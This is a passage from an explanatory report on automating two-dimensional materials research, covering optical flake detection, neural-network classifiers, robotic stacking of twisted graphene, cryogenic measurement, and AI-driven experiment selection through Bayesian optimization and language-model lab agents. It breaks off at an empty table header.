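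With standard refractive indices and green light of 550 nanometres, a silicon chip with 90 nanometres of oxide reflects about 10.0% of the light when bare and 8.6% with graphene on it, a contrast of 14%. Without the oxide, the figures are 36.8% and 37.0%, a difference too small to see. An oxide of about 300 nanometres also works well, because the extra path is then one and a half wavelengths of yellow light.

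Some crystals are much harder to see. A monolayer of hBN is nearly invisible on the usual chips, and the *QuPAINT* collection contains only 13 hBN monolayers. Davari and colleagues list several remedies, such as coating the silicon with silicon nitride or viewing the chip in blue light.

### Photographing a whole wafer

To find flakes on one wafer, the Stanford team's motorized microscope takes about 3,200 photographs of 20 megapixels each in about 45 minutes. A person first sets the focus at 10 to 50 points, and the lighting and camera settings stay fixed. If the searched area were the size of a football pitch, a 400-square-micrometre monolayer would be about the size of a large postage stamp.

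The team's software relies on colour alone. The oxide can vary in thickness by 5%, enough to change the colour of the background from one part of a wafer to another. The team therefore compared more than 200 monolayers with the chip around them and fitted a straight line for each colour channel. For red, the line is:

monolayer = 0.864 × background − 2.55

If the background has a red value of 150 on a scale of 0 to 255, a monolayer's should be about 127. The program marks clusters of pixels close to the predicted red, green and blue values, and a person then reviews each flagged image.

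Such rules are easy to write but tend to fail when the lighting changes. Davari and colleagues reproduce a test in which a rule-based program failed once the brightness fell by about 20%, while a neural network, which learns from labelled examples, still worked at less than half the original brightness. Neural networks need many more examples than rule-based programs, however, and in at least one case researchers found a network relying on image features that had no physical connection to the flake. *A Practical Flake Segmentation and Indexing Pipeline for Automated 2D Material Stacking* (2025), by physicists at Columbia University, describes a less demanding compromise that combines simple machine learning with a search for sharp edges but requires controlled lighting.

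Systems that combine a scanning microscope with detection software identify flakes correctly 60 to 97% of the time, according to Davari and colleagues. The rate depends on the material, the size of the flakes and the software.

### Khoa Luu's flake detectors

A shortage of labelled flakes was the main obstacle in Luu and Churchill's early work. For *Two-Dimensional Quantum Material Identification via Self-Attention and Soft-labeling in Deep Learning* (2022), Nguyen, Bisht and colleagues measured 101 hBN flakes and 30 graphene flakes with an atomic force microscope, which moves a fine vibrating tip over a surface to record its height. Even a small flake took at least half an hour to measure, so the whole set took more than 65 hours.

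A simple program trained on the hBN measurements then estimated the thickness of other hBN flakes from their colour, with an error of 4.0 nanometres. This is accurate enough to choose a protective hBN layer tens of nanometres thick. But 4 nanometres is about 12 atomic layers, so the program couldn't tell one layer from two. When the group applied it to graphene, the error rose to 8.15 nanometres.

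The same paper addresses incomplete labels. People who label crowded photographs miss some flakes, and a neural network then learns to treat those flakes as background. The group's method compares each supposed piece of background with the labelled flakes and, if they look alike, reduces the penalty for calling it a flake. The group tested the method on 2,102 images published by a Japanese team. Average precision rose from 72.4 to 75.7 for graphene and from 59.0 to 64.4 for hBN. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more real flakes, outlines them accurately and gives false ones low confidence.

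#### A new microscope

The group's later papers mostly concern what happens when conditions change. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Adapt*, start from how a camera records colour. For each colour channel, the recorded value is:

value = G × Σ S(λ) × I(λ) × R(λ)

The sum runs over the wavelengths λ. R is the reflectance, which depends on the flake and the chip. The lamp's spectrum I, the camera's sensitivity S and the white balance G depend on the microscope and its user. A network trained on one laboratory's recorded colours therefore also learns the effects of that laboratory's equipment and settings.

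The group generated 600,000 artificial images, for which it knew all four factors, and trained a network on them. On real photographs, the network correctly sorted only 41% of graphene flakes into those with one layer, two to nine layers, or ten layers. *φ-Adapt* estimates the white balance and reflectance in a real photograph and redraws it as it would look under the lighting in the artificial images. It then tunes these corrections, without labels, until the network classifies flakes with higher confidence. Accuracy rose to 88% for graphene and to between 86 and 94% for the other three materials.

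Tuning for confidence produced most of the improvement, raising the graphene figure to 74% even without the optical corrections. But a network can be confident and wrong, so a laboratory with a new microscope would still need some measured flakes to check the result. The three classes are also broad. On another group's images, where the network had to distinguish one, two, three and four layers of graphene, accuracy reached only 52%. The exact number of layers matters because quantum dots, for example, work much better in bilayer graphene than in a monolayer.

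AURORA could face this problem early, because the team plans to develop the software in Fayetteville and use it in Salt Lake City. Using identical microscopes, lamps and chips at both sites would avoid much of it.

#### A new material

A search for new materials will also turn up crystals that the network has never seen. Pandey, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *CLIFF* that a network trained further on a new crystal loses accuracy on the old ones. When they trained a network on four materials in turn, its accuracy on hBN fell from 91% to 11% after it was trained on graphene, and to 5% by the end.

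Their remedy leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small correction for each new material. It also stores up to 100 old examples per class and mixes them into later training. The table shows accuracy on each material after the last round.

| Material, in order of training | Ordinary further training | CLIFF | All four materials together |
|---|---|---|---|
| hBN | 5% | 56% | 93% |
| Graphene | 3% | 45% | 92% |
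| Molybdenum disulfide | 1% | 44% | 91% |
| Tungsten ditelluride | 63% | 83% | 93% |
| Average | 18% | 57% | 92% |

CLIFF greatly improves on ordinary further training, and nearly all of the gain comes from the stored examples. Without them and the related training step, the average drops to 19%. Training on all the data together still works far better. Pandey and colleagues argue that retraining a large model for every new crystal takes too much computing, but retraining seems the better choice for a laboratory with a few thousand images.

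The test is also harder than the task in an automated laboratory. The network had to identify the material as well as the thickness, and the retrained version often misclassified earlier materials as the most recent one. A robot's control software would already have a record of which crystal was on the tape, so it could load the right model.

#### A model that explains its choices

*QuPAINT* is a vision-language model that takes a photograph and a written question, and returns a list of flakes with their positions and thicknesses, plus an explanation. Because real monolayers are scarce, the group calculated how they should look and pasted artificial ones onto clean areas of real photographs. The model also receives a map of how much each patch differs in colour from the bare chip, which makes it less dependent on the lighting. The median difference is 8.1 units for monolayers and 20.8 for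 thick flakes.

The largest version reached an average precision of 37.3 for monolayers, compared with 24.1 for *φ-Adapt* and 19.8 for the best general-purpose detector. Even at that precision, it still makes many mistakes. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2022 because the new collection covers more materials and conditions.

The explanations don't seem to help the model find more flakes. The group trained two smaller versions, one with standard explanations and one with explanations written for each image. Both located 29.3% of the flakes they were asked about. The second was slightly better at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, which is useful if a person or robot checks the answers in order of confidence.

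The group also trained these smaller versions without tungsten ditelluride to test how they would handle an unfamiliar crystal. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of real flakes found with the share of reported flakes that are real. The version with image-specific explanations scored 23.0 on tungsten ditelluride and between 17.9 and 43.4 on the seven materials it had seen, so unfamiliarity alone did not make it fail. But 99.5% of the tungsten ditelluride flakes were thick, so the result gives little evidence of how well it would find monolayers of a new crystal, which AURORA would often need to do.

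### Nine good flakes and a hundred bad ones

Because usable flakes are rare, even a very good detector can flag mostly unusable ones. Suppose a chip holds 10,000 flakes, of which 10 are usable, and a detector finds 95% of the usable ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 9 usable flakes and about 100 unusable ones (1% of 9,990). Only about 9% of the flagged flakes are usable, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all the flakes correctly.

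Those numbers are invented, but monolayers of some real materials are about as rare. The *QuPAINT* collection has 148 monolayers among 142,612 flakes of tungsten ditelluride, or one in 964. The same detector would find 141 of them but also return 1,425 false alarms, so again only 9% of its detections would be real. For graphene, where 1,856 of 8,207 flakes are monolayers, 97% would be real. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. A program that labelled every flake in the collection as thick would be 98% accurate but would miss every thin flake.

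How much the false alarms matter depends on how the flagged flakes are used. A person could look through 110 flagged images in perhaps ten minutes, which is far less work than inspecting 10,000 flakes. Measuring all 110 with an atomic force microscope, at half an hour each, would take 55 hours. A robot that picked flakes directly from the list would usually pick a bad one.

A second test with the same error rates would leave about 9 good flakes and 1 bad one if its errors were independent of the first test's. They probably wouldn't be if the second test were another neural network analysing the same photograph, since both networks may well misclassify the same flakes. A different kind of measurement is safer. The QPress, for example, can also shine a laser on a flake and analyse the returning light, which gives separate evidence of the flake's material and thickness. MonArk also has instruments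 for optical spectroscopy, but it is unclear whether its robots use them to check flakes before stacking.

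## How are flakes stacked, made into devices and measured?

*Development and Implementation of the Optical Cataloger for Automatic 2D Crystallite Identification* (Faltermeier, Wyss and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope at MonArk designed to make such a second check with a laser. After a flake is confirmed, a person or a machine still has to lift it, combine it with others and attach wires to make a device, then cool the device to near absolute zero.

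A stack of four flakes illustrates these steps. The middle two are graphene monolayers, twisted relative to each other by about 1.1°, the magic angle at which a pair can superconduct. The outer two are thicker flakes of hBN, which protect the graphene. Physicists have made such stacks by hand for years, and a robot in China has now made one that superconducts.

### Lifting one flake with another

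The usual technique is the van der Waals pickup method. Its main tool is a stamp, a small lump of clear silicone rubber coated with a film of plastic such as polycarbonate. Temperature changes how soft the plastic is and how well it grips. To build the sandwich, a researcher working under a microscope goes through five steps:

1. Press the stamp onto the top hBN flake and lift the flake off its chip.
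2. Lower the hBN onto the first graphene flake. The attraction between the two crystals pulls the graphene off its chip.
3. Turn the stage by the intended twist angle and pick up the second graphene flake in the same way.
4. Pick up the bottom hBN flake.
5. Lower the finished stack onto a clean chip, heat the plastic until it lets go, and wash away what remains of it with solvent.

The plastic leaves residue on every surface it touches, but in this method it touches only the upper face of the top hBN flake. The inner faces have touched only their chips and other crystals. If the stack were built upward from the chip instead, the stamp would touch the upper face of each flake as it set it down, and the next flake would trap the residue, leaving one clean interface at most. Davari and colleagues therefore consider pickup the only viable way to build stacks of more than two layers with clean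 interfaces. They expect the final solvent wash to do little harm because the inner faces are already pressed together by then.

Some dirt still gets between the layers, usually as bubbles. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *For layered 2D materials, robotics produces cleaner interfaces between stacked sheets* describes how engineers at New York University and Brookhaven National Laboratory used a robot to apply force and heat together, making very clean graphene stacks of up to 7.5 square millimetres. That is nearly 19,000 times the area of the 400-square-micrometre monolayers that researchers prefer for twisted graphene. Pressing the layers on a heated chip pushes polymer residue out from between them, according to the Department of Energy's *For Layered 2D Materials, Robotics Produces Cleaner Interfaces Between Stacked Sheets* (2024). Brookhaven's stacker can move its stamp in three directions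 and tilt or turn it about three axes, so it can repeat a carefully tuned press far more exactly than a person can by hand.

### Setting the twist

An ordinary photograph of two graphene flakes doesn't show the angle between their rows of atoms. The "tear-and-stack" method avoids this problem by making both layers from one flake. The researcher tears or cuts a monolayer in two, picks up the first half, turns the stage by 1.1° and picks up the second half. The two halves started with the same orientation, so the twist between them should equal the rotation of the stage.

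In Li and colleagues' version, a pulsed laser cuts the graphene beforehand and leaves a gap of about 5 micrometres. The cut gives each half a straight edge, which the team later uses to measure the angle from a photograph.

Tear-and-stack works only when both layers are the same material. If the layers are different crystals, such as graphene and tungsten diselenide, the researcher has to find the orientation of each. Some optical measurements can show this because their signal depends on how the light's polarization lines up with the rows of atoms. Otherwise, the researcher can estimate the orientation from a flake's straight edges, since crystals tend to break along particular directions. Davari and colleagues warn that matching an optical measurement to a flake's edges adds error to the twist. This problem would come up much more often in a search through unfamiliar combinations than in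 research on twisted graphene.

### Keeping out the air

Graphene and hBN tolerate ordinary air, but many other crystals don't. For example, niobium diselenide, the superconductor in Columbia University's 2D qubits, needs protection from oxygen. Sealing a sensitive layer between hBN flakes protects it, so it is vulnerable only from peeling until the last pickup.

Laboratories therefore stack such crystals inside gloveboxes filled with nitrogen or argon. The University of Washington's *2D Materials Foundry* does every step, from crystal to sealed stack, in connected argon gloveboxes with less than 0.1 parts per million of oxygen and water. Even that may not be enough for the most delicate work, since Davari and colleagues cite evidence that contaminants below this level can degrade 2D materials. A high vacuum is cleaner, but working in it is slower and requires more complex equipment.

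Gloveboxes also make the chemistry harder, because solvents such as acetone, which people use in preparing stamps, wear out the filters that remove oxygen and moisture. Positioning a tiny crystal by hand is difficult through thick rubber gloves, so motorized controls help. According to Davari Dolatabadi and colleagues, MonArk's linked gloveboxes contain equipment for stacking, patterning, metal deposition, etching and packaging. A sensitive crystal could in principle go through every step without being exposed to air.

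### Attaching wires to a sandwich

A finished stack is a transparent patch a few tens of micrometres across, with the graphene sealed inside an insulator. To reach the graphene, researchers etch through the whole stack and deposit metal against the exposed edge. This contact works surprisingly well, even though the metal touches only a line of carbon one atom high.

Patterning determines which parts of the chip are etched and where metal is left. A technician coats the chip with a thin layer of polymer, called a resist, and removes it from selected areas. Etching then cuts only where the chip is bare. To make wires, the technician covers everything with metal and dissolves the remaining resist, which carries away the metal on top of it. Li and colleagues drew their patterns with an electron beam. Their contacts were 5 nanometres of chromium under 50 nanometres of gold, and thinner layers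 of the same metals formed a gate electrode on top.

The directory entry *MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry* lists two patterning tools at the Fayetteville laboratory. The NanoFrazor uses a heated tip, like that of an atomic force microscope, to turn resist directly into vapour, and can draw features as small as 50 nanometres. It fits inside a glovebox, so it is suitable for air-sensitive crystals. The µMLA scans ultraviolet light over the resist. Its finest features are 600 nanometres, but it covers 10 square millimetres a minute, so a chip one centimetre square takes ten minutes. It makes sense to draw the tiny gates of a quantum dot with the NanoFrazor and the wide leads and connection pads with the µMLA.

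The laboratory has a vacuum system that can deposit metal by knocking atoms off a target or by evaporating the metal with an electron beam. It can also clean a surface with argon ions immediately before depositing the metal. The last stage is packaging, which involves fixing the chip in a holder and running fine wires from its pads to the holder's terminals.

### Why the device has to be cold

Heat shakes a device at random, and the typical energy of this shaking is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature:

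thermal energy = 86.2 µeV per kelvin × temperature

One µeV is a millionth of an electronvolt. Thermal energy is about 25,900 µeV at room temperature and 345 µeV at 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. At 10 millikelvin, a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, it is 0.86 µeV.

The MIT qubit made of 2D materials shows why the last step matters. It runs at 2.0 gigahertz, and the energy between its states 0 and 1 is Planck's constant times that frequency, or 8.3 µeV. If the qubit is in balance with its surroundings, the chance of finding it in state 1 is:

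P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(E/kT))

Here E is the energy gap and kT is the thermal energy. At 4 kelvin the probability is 49%, so the qubit is almost equally likely to start in either state. At 10 millikelvin the probability is about 1 in 15,000.

MonArk's dilution refrigerator reaches 10 millikelvin, but a device inside can be warmer because its wires bring in heat and electrical noise. If the noise kept this qubit at 50 millikelvin, it would be in state 1 about 13% of the time. The refrigerator's wiring therefore has several stages of filters.

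The refrigerator has 100 wires for slow electrical signals, eight lines for high-frequency signals, windows that let in light and a 12-tesla magnet. Li and colleagues' device had 24 contacts, so four like it would use nearly all the slow wires. Qubits also need high-frequency lines, and eight would serve only a few qubits at a time. The laboratory's optical cryostat is simpler but reaches only 1.9 kelvin, which is not cold enough to show the superconductivity that began to appear near 1 kelvin in the Chinese device.

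### Reading a twist angle from a voltage

Once the device is cold, a researcher sends a small current through two contacts and measures the voltage between two others. Because the current and voltage have separate contacts, the contacts' resistance hardly affects the result. The current has to be small because it produces heat. Li and colleagues used 100 nanoamperes at 1.5 kelvin but only 1 nanoampere at 50 millikelvin. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the smaller current reduced heating 10,000-fold.

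A magnetic field pushes moving electrons toward one side of the device, creating a sideways voltage. Dividing this voltage by the current gives the Hall resistance, which shows how many mobile electrons there are per unit area:

Hall resistance = B / (n × e)

B is the magnetic field, n is the density of electrons and e is the charge of one electron. This also lets researchers measure the twist, because the angle determines the area of each repeat in the moiré pattern, and four electrons per repeat fill the flat band. For small angles in radians, the full-band density gives the angle directly:

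θ = a × √(√3 × n / 8)

With graphene's lattice spacing a of 0.246 nanometres and a measured density of 2.649 trillion electrons per square centimetre, θ is 0.0186 radians, or 1.07°. The resistance between two contacts depends only on the strip between them, and different pairs of contacts on the same device gave values of θ from 1.07° to 1.19°.

### How small failures multiply

During any pickup, a flake may stay on its chip, tear, fold, slide or trap a bubble. If each layer succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, a stack of n layers succeeds with probability p^n. At 90% per layer, a four-layer stack succeeds 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a ten-layer stack 35% of the time.

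| Success per layer | 4 layers | 10 layers | 29 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 5% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 23% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 75% |

A skilled person who succeeds at 90% of steps can still make sandwiches, because about two in three attempts work, but will rarely complete a tall stack. A late failure also wastes every flake already in the stack, including monolayers that may have taken hours to find.

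Real failures aren't fully independent, because one dirty stamp can spoil several layers. Later steps also cause losses. If patterning, etching, metal deposition and packaging each worked 95% of the time, the sandwich's 66% success rate would fall to 53%.

Hand-built flat-band devices do much worse than this. Li and colleagues mention yields below 1 in 20. If four pickups caused all the losses, that would mean a success rate below 47% per layer. But some losses surely have other causes, since a stack can look perfect and still have the wrong twist angle.

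### Robots that stack

The tallest column of the table comes from a real stack of 29 alternating layers of graphene and hBN. A Japanese team led by Satoru Masubuchi described the glovebox robot that assembled it in 2018. According to Davari and colleagues, the team estimated that a person would need more than 120 hours of continuous work to do the same job. The robot still needed a person to confirm the position of each layer.

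A University of Chicago robot stacks layers without an operator. It works in a vacuum and has built stacks of up to 80 layers, Mannix, Ye and colleagues report in *Robotic Four-Dimensional Pixel Assembly of van der Waals Solids*. It adds up to 30 layers an hour, places them to within a few micrometres and sets their angles to better than 0.2°, according to the conference abstract *Robotically Manufactured Complex van der Waals Heterostructures for Interlayer-Angle-Controlled Combinatorial Solids*.

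This machine works with tiles cut from sheets grown across a whole wafer, so the size and shape of each piece are known in advance. In that respect, the task is easier than working with peeled flakes, which are all different. The approach is excellent for crystals that can already be grown as good films, but a laboratory looking for new materials will often have only a small bulk crystal to peel.

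### One hundred twisted sandwiches

The robot that Li and colleagues described in May 2026 uses peeled flakes. It made 100 sandwiches of twisted graphene and hBN in about 200 hours, and the stacking itself took less than 90 minutes for each. People supplied the flakes on chips, with the graphene already cut by laser. One program located the flakes, another traced their outlines, and the software worked out each flake's position and angle. The robot then controlled the chip and stamp positions, the rotation, the microscope focus and the temperature.

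Contact is the hardest step to control. The stamp is curved, so it touches the chip at one point and the contact area spreads outward from there. Interference in the thin wedge of air around the contact area produces bright and dark circles called Newton's rings. The same effect makes a monolayer visible on oxide. The robot can track the rings with a camera to measure how far the contact has spread and how fast its edge is moving. It can push the edge forward by lowering the stamp or by heating it, since warm silicone expands.

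At first the speed varied widely from one stack to the next. The team used records from about 70 stacks to train a reinforcement-learning program, which learns from a score what to do in each situation. The method, soft actor-critic, trains two neural networks together. The actor proposes an action, such as a small change in height or temperature, and the critic estimates the eventual score. "Soft" means that the program is also rewarded for varying its actions, which makes it less likely to settle too early on a mediocre strategy.

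After training, the program adjusted height and temperature together, and the speeds clustered around the target of 0.5 micrometres per second. At that speed, the contact edge takes 40 seconds to cross a flake 20 micrometres wide. Training improved control, but the main results don't show whether it also reduced twist errors or broke fewer flakes. Although the program learned how to move a stamp, people still chose which stacks to build.

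#### How accurate was it?

About 52.4% of the stacks came within 0.1° of the intended angle, and 49.5% came within 2 micrometres of the intended sideways position. If the two errors were unrelated, about a quarter of the stacks would meet both standards. However, missing the position by a few micrometres often does little harm if the flakes still overlap enough to fit a device.

The angle figure needs more caution because the team measured these angles in optical photographs, using the visible edges of the flakes. For some stacks aimed at 1.1°, it also used an atomic force microscope to measure the moiré pattern, which reveals the twist between the atomic lattices. These measurements showed a typical error of about 0.5° either way, or a range of 0.6° to 1.6°, far wider than the magic angle's tolerance of 0.2°. The paper gives the number of these stacks as six in one place and 14 in another.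 It also leaves out samples with very uneven moiré patterns or none at all, so the full set was probably worse.

The difference is likely due to the layers slipping. Two graphene sheets at a slight twist can slide over each other with almost no friction. The robot's stage turns with a precision better than 0.01°, but it can't hold a sheet in place afterward.

Atomic force microscopy showed a twist angle of about 1.3° in the team's best device before they added the last hBN flake. Later electrical measurements gave about 1.1°. The layers had apparently rotated during the final steps and, by chance, ended up at the magic angle.

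The finished device superconducted. Below a few tens of kelvin it became insulating at certain electron densities, as expected for a flat band, and near 1 kelvin a superconducting region appeared next to one of those densities. Its resistance also changed with current and magnetic field as expected for a superconductor. Measurements through other contacts revealed two more superconducting regions. This is convincing evidence that a robot-built stack can be clean and uniform enough for demanding physics experiments.

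The robot's 52.4% doesn't show that it beats the manual yield of less than 1 in 20, because the manual figure counts usable samples and the robot's counts stacks whose edges lined up. A fair comparison would need the share of the robot's magic-angle attempts that became working superconductors, but the paper describes one such device in detail without giving a rate. The gain in speed is clearer. The robot makes a stack every two hours, so it can make up for many failures as long as someone keeps supplying flakes.

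#### What people still did

The robot automated only the stacking. It did not peel the crystals, cut the graphene or map the moiré patterns, nor did it pattern, etch, add metal to or test the devices. According to the paper, three people made the devices and took the low-frequency electrical measurements, and eleven labelled images to train the vision software. Researchers used the moiré maps to choose the most uniform part of a stack for the electrodes. The robot worked in ordinary air, so it would need a glovebox or similar protection for more sensitive crystals.

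### What MonArk's stacker has shown

MonArk has promised robotic stacking since 2021, and Davari Dolatabadi and colleagues listed it among the foundry's services in March 2025. But the foundry's public descriptions don't include results like those Li and colleagues report. In April 2025 Faltermeier and colleagues wrote that the flake-finding microscope was "designed to be integrated" with separate peeling and stacking robots, in an equipment line that "will be housed" in a glovebox.

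Other descriptions suggest that the line was unfinished when they were written. Montana State University's undated *MonArk Quantum Foundry Tools* calls the automated pipelines "in development". The directory of the Fayetteville equipment lists no stacker. In August 2026 Davari and colleagues compared the stacking robots in Japan, Brookhaven and Chicago but left out MonArk's, as they did with peeling machines.

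There are no public figures for how many stacks the MonArk stacker has built, how accurately it sets the twist angle or how often it succeeds, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it matches the Chinese robot. The stacker may still work well. A foundry that builds devices for other people may have little time to write papers about its machines.

The University of Arkansas' *No Small Feat*, a profile of Hugh Churchill, reports that automation makes some steps nearly 100 times faster, but doesn't identify the steps. It also reports that a spinout company, Atomic Sandwiches Quantum Foundry, is commercializing the technology in nearby Bentonville with three full-time workers.

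The same profile describes the work that people still do in Churchill's laboratory. Brycelynn Bailey, a graduate student, runs the dilution refrigerator, adjusts the magnetic field and measures currents and voltages in superconductor-semiconductor devices. Alton Holscher, an undergraduate, makes devices that confine electrons in twisted bilayer graphene. The university writes that the foundry automates the process "wherever possible", but students evidently still do a good deal of the fabrication and cold measurement.

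AURORA is meant to automate these stages too, partly to make devices more consistent. The University of Utah explained in July 2026 that supposedly identical devices, even from the same laboratory, often behave differently because people do so much of the work by hand. AURORA's machines are meant to standardize the steps and record every setting.

Fabrication may be harder to automate than stacking. Factories can pattern silicon wafers automatically because every chip has the same layout, but each stack of peeled flakes has its own outline, bubbles and uneven patches, so a person looks at it and decides where the electrodes should go. Software could learn to do this from images and moiré maps, but it would need records of which choices led to working devices, and a laboratory collects those slowly when students build devices one at a time.

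## How can AI decide which experiment to run next?

AURORA's AI models are meant to use one device's measurements to "decide what to build next", in the words of the University of Utah. Software already chooses settings well, such as how fast to peel a tape. AI agents can also run some experiments on familiar 2D materials with little help. Choosing which untried material or stack to make into a device is much harder, and there is little evidence yet that AI can do it well.

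It helps to separate three jobs:

- **Tuning a process.** The material is fixed, and the software looks for the settings that work best.
- **Choosing a material or stack.** The software picks which crystals to combine, in which order and at which twist angles.
- **Planning an experiment.** The software turns a request into a series of steps and changes the plan when a step fails.

Public descriptions of AURORA mostly concern choosing materials and planning experiments. The University of Arkansas says AI will help identify promising new quantum materials faster. The University of Utah's materials science department expects users to design their experiments with AI, on a platform that learns from each experiment. This design work could include tuning, but the department doesn't mention it. Neither university has named an algorithm, the score the software is meant to improve, or the data it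 will start from.

### Bayesian optimization

Suppose a robot peels flakes, and its operators want the combination of speed, temperature and number of folds that yields the most good ones. Testing ten values of each would take 1,000 runs. Bayesian optimization usually needs far fewer, because it uses the results so far to choose each new trial:

1. The operators decide which settings to vary and which score to maximize, such as good flakes per chip.
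2. The robot runs a few starting trials, spread across the possible settings.
3. A statistical model, often a Gaussian process, predicts the score for every untested combination. It assumes that similar settings give similar scores. Each prediction has a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is small near settings the robot has tried and large far from them.
4. A formula called an acquisition function combines μ and σ into one number, the value of running that trial.
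5. The robot runs the trial with the highest value. The operators add the result to the data and repeat from step 3 until further gains look unlikely.

A common acquisition function is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a trial would beat the best score so far, f. A trial that fails to beat f counts as zero:

EI = (μ − f) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − f) / σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

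For example, suppose the best run so far gave 3 good flakes, and the model predicts 3.2 ± 0.1 for setting A and 2.8 ± 1.0 for setting B.

| Setting | Prediction | z | Chance of beating 3 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 ± 0.1 | 2.0 | 98% | 0.20 |
| B | 2.8 ± 1.0 | −0.2 | 42% | 0.31 |

For A, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.977 + 0.1 × 0.054 = 0.20. For B, it gives −0.2 × 0.421 + 1.0 × 0.391 = 0.31. The method therefore selects B, even though B will probably do worse than the record. When B beats the record, the average margin is 0.73 flakes, compared with about 0.2 for A.

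If B yields 4 flakes, that becomes the new record, and A is no longer worth trying. If B yields 2, the model predicts poor results near B with less uncertainty, and A will probably come next.

Counting a bad trial as zero makes sense in a search for a recipe, since the operators can go back to the old recipe. A is the better choice for someone who just needs flakes this afternoon, because its average yield is higher.

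### Thirty ways to peel a crystal

In *Autonomous robotic mechanical exfoliation of two-dimensional semiconductors combined with Bayesian optimization* (2024), Yang, Idehara and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Kyoto University tested the method on a real peeling robot. Three desktop robotic arms folded the tape, pressed flakes of tungsten diselenide onto a chip and carried the chip to a microscope, where machine vision found the monolayers. The team varied the type of tape, the number of folds, the peeling speed and the number of transfers.

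The team generated 12,000 combinations of these settings. It chose the first ten using a statistical rule that avoids trials with overlapping information, and averaged the results of each trial over four chips. Photographing a chip took about 20 minutes, so photographing four chips for every combination would take nearly two years of continuous work, compared with 40 hours for 30 trials.

Choosing the score was harder than it sounds. The number of monolayers and their total area both varied too much between identical runs to guide the search. The team therefore used a steadier score:

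score = a₁ × n/N + a₂ × S/(100 × N)

N is the number of monolayers larger than 10 square micrometres, n is the number larger than 100, and S is the total area of all N monolayers. The first term is the share of monolayers that are large, and the second is their average area in units of 100 square micrometres. The weights a₁ and a₂ set how much each term counts.

Dividing by N makes the score steadier, but it also removes most of the reward for making more flakes. For example, a chip with a single monolayer of 200 square micrometres scores higher than one with ten monolayers of that size and ten of 50 square micrometres, as long as both weights are positive, even though most researchers would rather have the second chip.

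The robot reached its best score by the 23rd of 30 trials. Yang and colleagues estimate that a random search would have needed 485 trials on average, but they simulated those searches and scored them with a model they had fitted to the robot's trials. Bayesian optimization probably saved many trials, but the 21-fold advantage is uncertain because it depends on the model being right about thousands of settings that nobody tested. Running the robot on 30 random settings would have been a more convincing test.

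In the fitted model, fewer folds were better, probably because folding breaks up large flakes, and the thickness of the tape's glue mattered more than its stickiness. This fits the Stanford team's suspicion that the tape caused much of the variation in their results.

The peeling machines that Davari and colleagues reviewed lack this kind of feedback. Adding it to MonArk's machine would be a sensible early project for AURORA, since trials are quick and the flakes are easy to count. Stacking also has settings to tune, and the robot that Li and colleagues described already improves by applying reinforcement learning to records of its own stacking runs.

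### Qumus, a minilab run by language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again. In a May 2026 paper called *Qumus*, physicists at Princeton University and their collaborators described a system of the same name that connects several such agents to a tabletop robotic laboratory.

A lead agent receives a request in ordinary language and divides the work among four others. They look up earlier experiments, check the stock and instruments, design devices, and operate the machines. The agent that operates the machines can combine simple commands, such as moving an arm or heating a stage, into new procedures. People wrote those simple commands, which limits what a mistaken agent can do to the hardware.

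To test whether the system could improve a recipe, the researchers erased its experimental history and asked for a graphene flake larger than 200 square micrometres. The lead agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, could change the chip temperature, the heating time, how many times the machine rubbed the tape, and the peeling speed. Its first recipe narrowly missed the target. Some later recipes produced far fewer flakes, so the agent moved back toward the ones that had worked better. The fifth run succeeded, after just over four hours.

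The good first guess shows an advantage of language models, which have learned something about tape and graphite from their training text, while Bayesian optimization normally starts with no knowledge of either. But the paper doesn't compare the five recipes with five repeats of the first one. If the first recipe had a one-in-three chance of yielding a large enough flake each time, repeating it would have succeeded within five runs 87% of the time. The result therefore shows that the agents can run a search without help, but not that they search efficiently. A laboratory could use a language model to suggest the starting settings and Bayesian optimization to choose the later ones.

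#### A transistor in 90 minutes

The researchers also asked Qumus to make a graphene transistor. Its agents found graphene in stock but no hBN, so they had the robot peel some. They then chose flakes that fitted together, worked out a layout and stacked the hBN and graphene on metal contacts. Nobody intervened during the job, which took about 90 minutes and involved 30 steps and 18 decisions.

People had made the contacts in advance and loaded the chip that carried them. The paper shows photographs of the finished transistor but reports no electrical measurements, so it is unclear how well the device works. Qumus therefore chose its next steps using what a microscope can see, such as a flake's size. AURORA plans to use a device's behavior near absolute zero, which takes much longer to measure.

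#### Two mistakes in one run

In another run, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the language model, the researchers removed a chip while Qumus was using it to make hBN flakes. The cameras showed the chip was gone, and the agents started again with a new one. Then one agent mislabelled the new material graphene, and the search found no hBN. The lead agent detected that the database still contained no hBN flakes and ordered a third chip, and this attempt succeeded.

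This is a useful skill in a laboratory that runs overnight. But both errors were obvious, because the first left a chip missing and the second left a database entry missing. A wrong label that produced a plausible result would be more dangerous, because the wrong flake could end up in a device and the error could end up in the training data.

So far, Qumus has worked only with graphene and hBN, two of the most familiar 2D crystals. It also works in open air, and its designers call moving it into a glovebox a critical next step. It spends most of its time moving parts, focusing the microscope, and heating and cooling, so a faster language model would save little time.

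### From stack to measurement

An agent that planned a complete AURORA experiment would also have to place electrodes on each irregular stack and choose the measurements. Researchers have tested both tasks separately.

In *Domain advantage in two-dimensional quantum-device design with multi-modal agentic harness*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 54 layout tasks, three for each of 18 real stacks. In one task, the agent had to trace the materials in microscope images. In another, it received the outlines and had to design a device with eight contacts and two gates. In the third, it had to go from the images to a finished layout. The team, from the company GaugeForge, the Weizmann Institute, MIT and other institutions, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary coding tools and then with QlayBot, the team's own set of specialized tools.

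| Task | Passed with ordinary tools | Passed with QlayBot |
|---|---|---|
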